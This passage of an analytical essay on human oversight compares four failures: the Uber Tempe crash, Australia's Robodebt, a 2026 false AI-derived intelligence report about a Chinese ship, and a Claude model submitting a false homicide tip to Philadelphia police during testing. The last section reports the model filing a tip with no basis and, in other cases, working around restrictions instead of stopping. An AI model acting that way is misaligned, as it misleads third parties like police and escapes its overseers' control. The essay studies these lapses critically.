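It is harder to find out from a questionnaire what effect that influence had. Suppose the hiring firm's personnel director tells a pollster that she consults staff about new technology. She may have emailed everyone a link to a feedback form a week after signing the contract. She may have met the staff representative, heard his objections to ranking apprentices and gone ahead anyway. Or she may have dropped the apprentices from the ranking because of his objections. The OECD's data would show the same answer in all three cases.

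Surveys would be more useful if they asked whether workers' representatives heard about the software before or after the firm chose it, what they asked for and what they got, and whether the firm has ever abandoned a system because staff objected. In a laboratory experiment, workers and managers from three German firms agreed on changes to a design, but surveys of real workplaces rarely go into that much detail.

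Even a complete list of objections and concessions could mislead researchers about how much power a works council has. A council that has not objected to anything in five years may be too weak to bother, or so feared that management only proposes software it will accept. To tell which, researchers would need to see the plans that management dropped before the council heard of them.

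## Four failures and the role people had in each

Researchers rarely see the plans that a company dropped or the objections it ignored, but after a serious failure, an official inquiry can demand internal emails and legal advice. Two of the four cases here, a fatal crash in Arizona and an Australian welfare scheme, led to such an inquiry. The other two date from 2026, and much less is known about them. Useful questions for each case are what the human was supposed to do, what that person could know and change, who decided to use the system, and who answered for the harm.

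### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, a job very close to pure technical monitoring.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in November 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds:

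| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| Next 4 seconds | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it can't predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises the danger but waits one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms |
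| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. It named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television talent show, but Vasquez later said that she was only listening to it and had been looking at a work device.

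The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and it had done little to prevent the kind of complacency seen in flight simulations decades earlier. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Two further factors, according to the NTSB, were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona had supervised the tests too loosely.

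Vasquez had a brake pedal and a view of the road, which is more than many monitors have. But she couldn't bring back the second driver, remove the one-second delay or postpone the tests. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had warned executives by email that the test cars were routinely in accidents. He knew more than she did about the risks of the whole programme but couldn't stop it either.

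Uber soon settled with Herzberg's relatives for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had real control over the car and didn't use it, so she was only partly a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls. The criminal case was still lopsided, because it dealt with one evening's inattention and left out the decisions that made inattention likely and deadly. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, watched them in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on, changes that even a perfect monitor in Vasquez's seat could not have made.

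### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It was much simpler than a self-driving car and probably would not count as AI under EU law. Welfare entitlements in Australia depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual figure. The software divided that figure evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

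Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job and then claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. The benefit rules and amounts are invented, but the method is the one the government used:

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
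| What averaging implies she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | None | A$600 |
| Benefit the software allows | None | A$150 |

She reported everything honestly and owes nothing. But the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850. She gets a letter asking her to explain the discrepancy, perhaps with payslips from several years ago. If she doesn't reply or has lost the payslips, the averaged figure stands. Before the scheme, staff would normally have checked with her employer.

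A technical monitor would have found very little wrong. The software divided by 26 correctly, matched the right people and sent out the letters as designed. Averaging even gave the right answer for people who earned the same amount every fortnight. The scheme was unlawful because an average, by itself, does not prove that anyone was overpaid in a particular fortnight. This flaw was in the specification, so no test of the software against that specification could have revealed it.

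A monitor who compared debts with payslips would have found many that were wrong, but someone still had to decide what the errors meant. The people who ran the scheme had an error rate. In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing, but it explained this away as the process working properly.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that several people had been in a position to stop the scheme:

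- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not pass on their warning.
- Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had known that his department thought the law would have to change. The commission found that he failed to ask why the final version said otherwise, and that he allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings.
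- Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, according to the commission. She had told it that this was an oversight.

People with less power noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 about debts she could see were wrong. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone did not establish a debt. His rulings applied only to the cases before him. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

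By then the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against more than 430,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government refunded what it had collected, settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not sanction those who had already left.

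There is no responsibility gap here in Matthias's sense, because nothing in the software was unpredictable. Ministers and senior officials were in command of the scheme. They could decide whether, when and how to average incomes, they had lawyers to tell them whether they were allowed to, and they went ahead. The case is therefore strong evidence both that monitoring can't replace command and that people with the power of command don't necessarily use it well. A court, an outside body that could force an answer, ended the scheme.

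### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the American military received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

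An analyst at a special operations command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the fullest retelling of CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. The report circulated within the military in the standard format, which apparently made it look more reliable than it was.

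The military prepared to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, while Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials. The second version is more plausible because Schuler identifies the special operations analyst as the person who used the chatbot. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also unclear what made anyone look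 again. That is the most useful thing to know, because it would show whether a rule requiring someone to check the sources before a boarding had worked, or whether the military was lucky that an officer happened to be suspicious.

Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has said how carefully the analyst checked the answer or how much time the analyst had. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, explains it more carefully. She says bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their information is, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

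The analyst had access to the original intelligence and could have discarded the answer. The people who received the report had far more power, since they could send aircraft, but they saw only a tidy document. The equivalent in the hiring firm would be a recruiter who pastes the software's opinion into her own interview notes. A director reading them would think a person had already formed a judgement, and would have no reason to ask about the software.

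The decision to use AI came from the top. In January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had published a strategy for an "AI-first" military. According to The Jerusalem Post, it was meant to give all of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models. Each organisation seems to have been left to decide how to check what AI produced. Schuler reports that different parts of the military used different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the output.

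The office that might have filled this gap was short of people. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that Congress's audit agency found the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. A full staff of 10 could have worked on a rule for labelling intelligence reports that relied on a chatbot, even though it could not have read every report.

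No one has publicly taken responsibility for the report. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate. The senators also cited reports that a targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. According to Keating, the strike hit a school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

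### What should replace the loop?

The ship case shows that a "human in the loop" is not enough, because people were involved at every stage. One person asked the question, a person sent the report, others planned the operation, and armed people would have boarded the ship. Keating argues that having a human make the final decision doesn't remove the risks of AI in war if that decision depends on information an AI got wrong.

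Some American proposals from 2026 would describe the human's role more fully. The FedScoop commentary recommends that governments ask what a reviewer can actually know and do. The senators' letter is mostly about standards for intelligence work. In it, they ask for rules strong enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every circulated report, especially any that could lead to military action against a nuclear-armed country.

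In the ship case, FedScoop's questions would have exposed how little the report's recipients could see. The senators' standard deals directly with the false report, but nobody can guarantee that every error will be caught, and the standard doesn't specify who does the checking. A workable version might require the analyst to mark any conclusion that came from a chatbot, and an officer who had not written the report to read the original intelligence before anyone sends aircraft. It would also have to specify who may suspend the chatbot if such errors keep happening.

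Official US policy on autonomous weapons already avoids the phrase "in the loop". The Pentagon's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is broader, since commanders can exercise judgement when they choose a weapon as well as when they fire it, but it is also vague. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a chatbot that reads a ship's manifest, even if people with weapons are sent to the ship because of the chatbot's answer.

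### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its AI models, by having it make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a real case, though it had none.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip. They found it in the site's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

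Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes this and other cases. Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

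That rating seems fair for the false tip, since it never reached investigators. But that was because the site marked it as spam, which Anthropic had no control over. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the other cases. It left out names and many details, partly because the organisations involved asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes the company's judgement hard to check.

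People designed the test and looked at the results, but no person chose the page or decided to contact the police. Anthropic's staff had the best access in the four cases, because they could read what their model had done and could change or stop the test at any time. They still took weeks to find the tip. The people who run the police site had no role. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to take part in an experiment, and they could not have refused.

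Anthropic changed Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, which is a technical fix. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a decision about use. A monitoring fix, such as an alarm for outgoing forms or a daily review of what the models had done, would have let the tests continue on real websites, and somebody would have had to notice each mistake in time. With live access suspended, a model in one of these evaluations can't send the police a false tip even if monitoring fails.

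The suspension may limit what Anthropic learns about how Claude acts in the real world, because a test on a copy of a website is less realistic and a model may behave differently if it can tell that the site is fake. The suspension also covers only internal evaluations, while customers continue to use Claude on live websites. Anthropic made the decision itself and can reverse it.

Anthropic had made similar decisions before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and had briefly paused its own tests of such models and some training. None of these pauses would have prevented the false tip, which came from an ordinary web test of a model already on the market. People in command have to guess how far a problem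 extends, and Anthropic's first guess was too narrow.

### Comparing the four

| | Tempe | Robodebt | Chinese ship | False tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to do | Watch the road and take over | Check the debts that recipients disputed | Interpret intelligence and act on it | Design tests and review the results |
| What they could know | The driver could see the road | Senior officials had legal advice, and staff saw wrong debts | The analyst had the original intelligence, and later readers had only the report | Staff could read what the model had done |
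| What they could change | The driver could stop one car | Staff could correct single debts, and ministers could end the scheme | The analyst could discard the answer, and officials could cancel the operation | Staff could change or stop the tests |
| Who decided to use the system | Uber, with Arizona's permission | Ministers and senior officials | Pentagon leaders promoted AI, but it is unclear who approved this use | Anthropic |
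| Who answered for it | The driver, in a criminal court, while Uber paid a settlement | The government paid, and 12 officials broke the code of conduct | Nobody, publicly | Anthropic disclosed it and restricted its tests |

Better monitoring would have helped in three of the four cases. A driver watching the road might have saved Herzberg's life, an analyst who checked the manifest might have kept the aircraft on the ground, and the police would have learned in July if the review had been quicker. A monitor looking for faults could not have helped with Robodebt. Robodebt also did by far the most harm, although with only four cases that may be chance.

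Decisions about how to use the system mattered in all four failures. Uber removed the second driver, the Australian government adopted an unlawful method, the Pentagon rolled out chatbots faster than rules for checking them, and Anthropic let its models practise on other people's websites. In each case the person closest to the system could not have made that decision, or had no part in it. Blame fell hardest on the person closest to the system in Tempe, mostly on the government in Australia, and on the company in Philadelphia.

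It would be easy to conclude that organisations should put more people in command. But failures are a poor sample for that purpose. Suppose that 900 organisations only monitor their AI systems and 100 also have someone in command, and that 2% of each group has a serious failure. Command then makes no difference at all. There are 18 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. Anyone who picks four of these 20 at random has a good chance of finding only organisations without command:

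(18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.63

63% of the time, every failure in the sample would seem to support human-in-command oversight, even though that oversight had no effect. The four real cases weren't even a random sample, because inquiries and reporters look into failures that are deadly, expensive or strange.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Miller's email and the Australian lawyers' advice stand out because of what happened next. Plenty of managers send worried emails about projects that turn out fine, and nobody publishes those. Judging how well such warnings predict failure would require counting the false alarms as well.

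Successes are even harder to find. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. The public did not learn of it until the 1990s. A director who rejects a bad ranking system leaves at most a line in the minutes, and because the firm never used the system, nobody will ever know how many applicants it would have treated unfairly.
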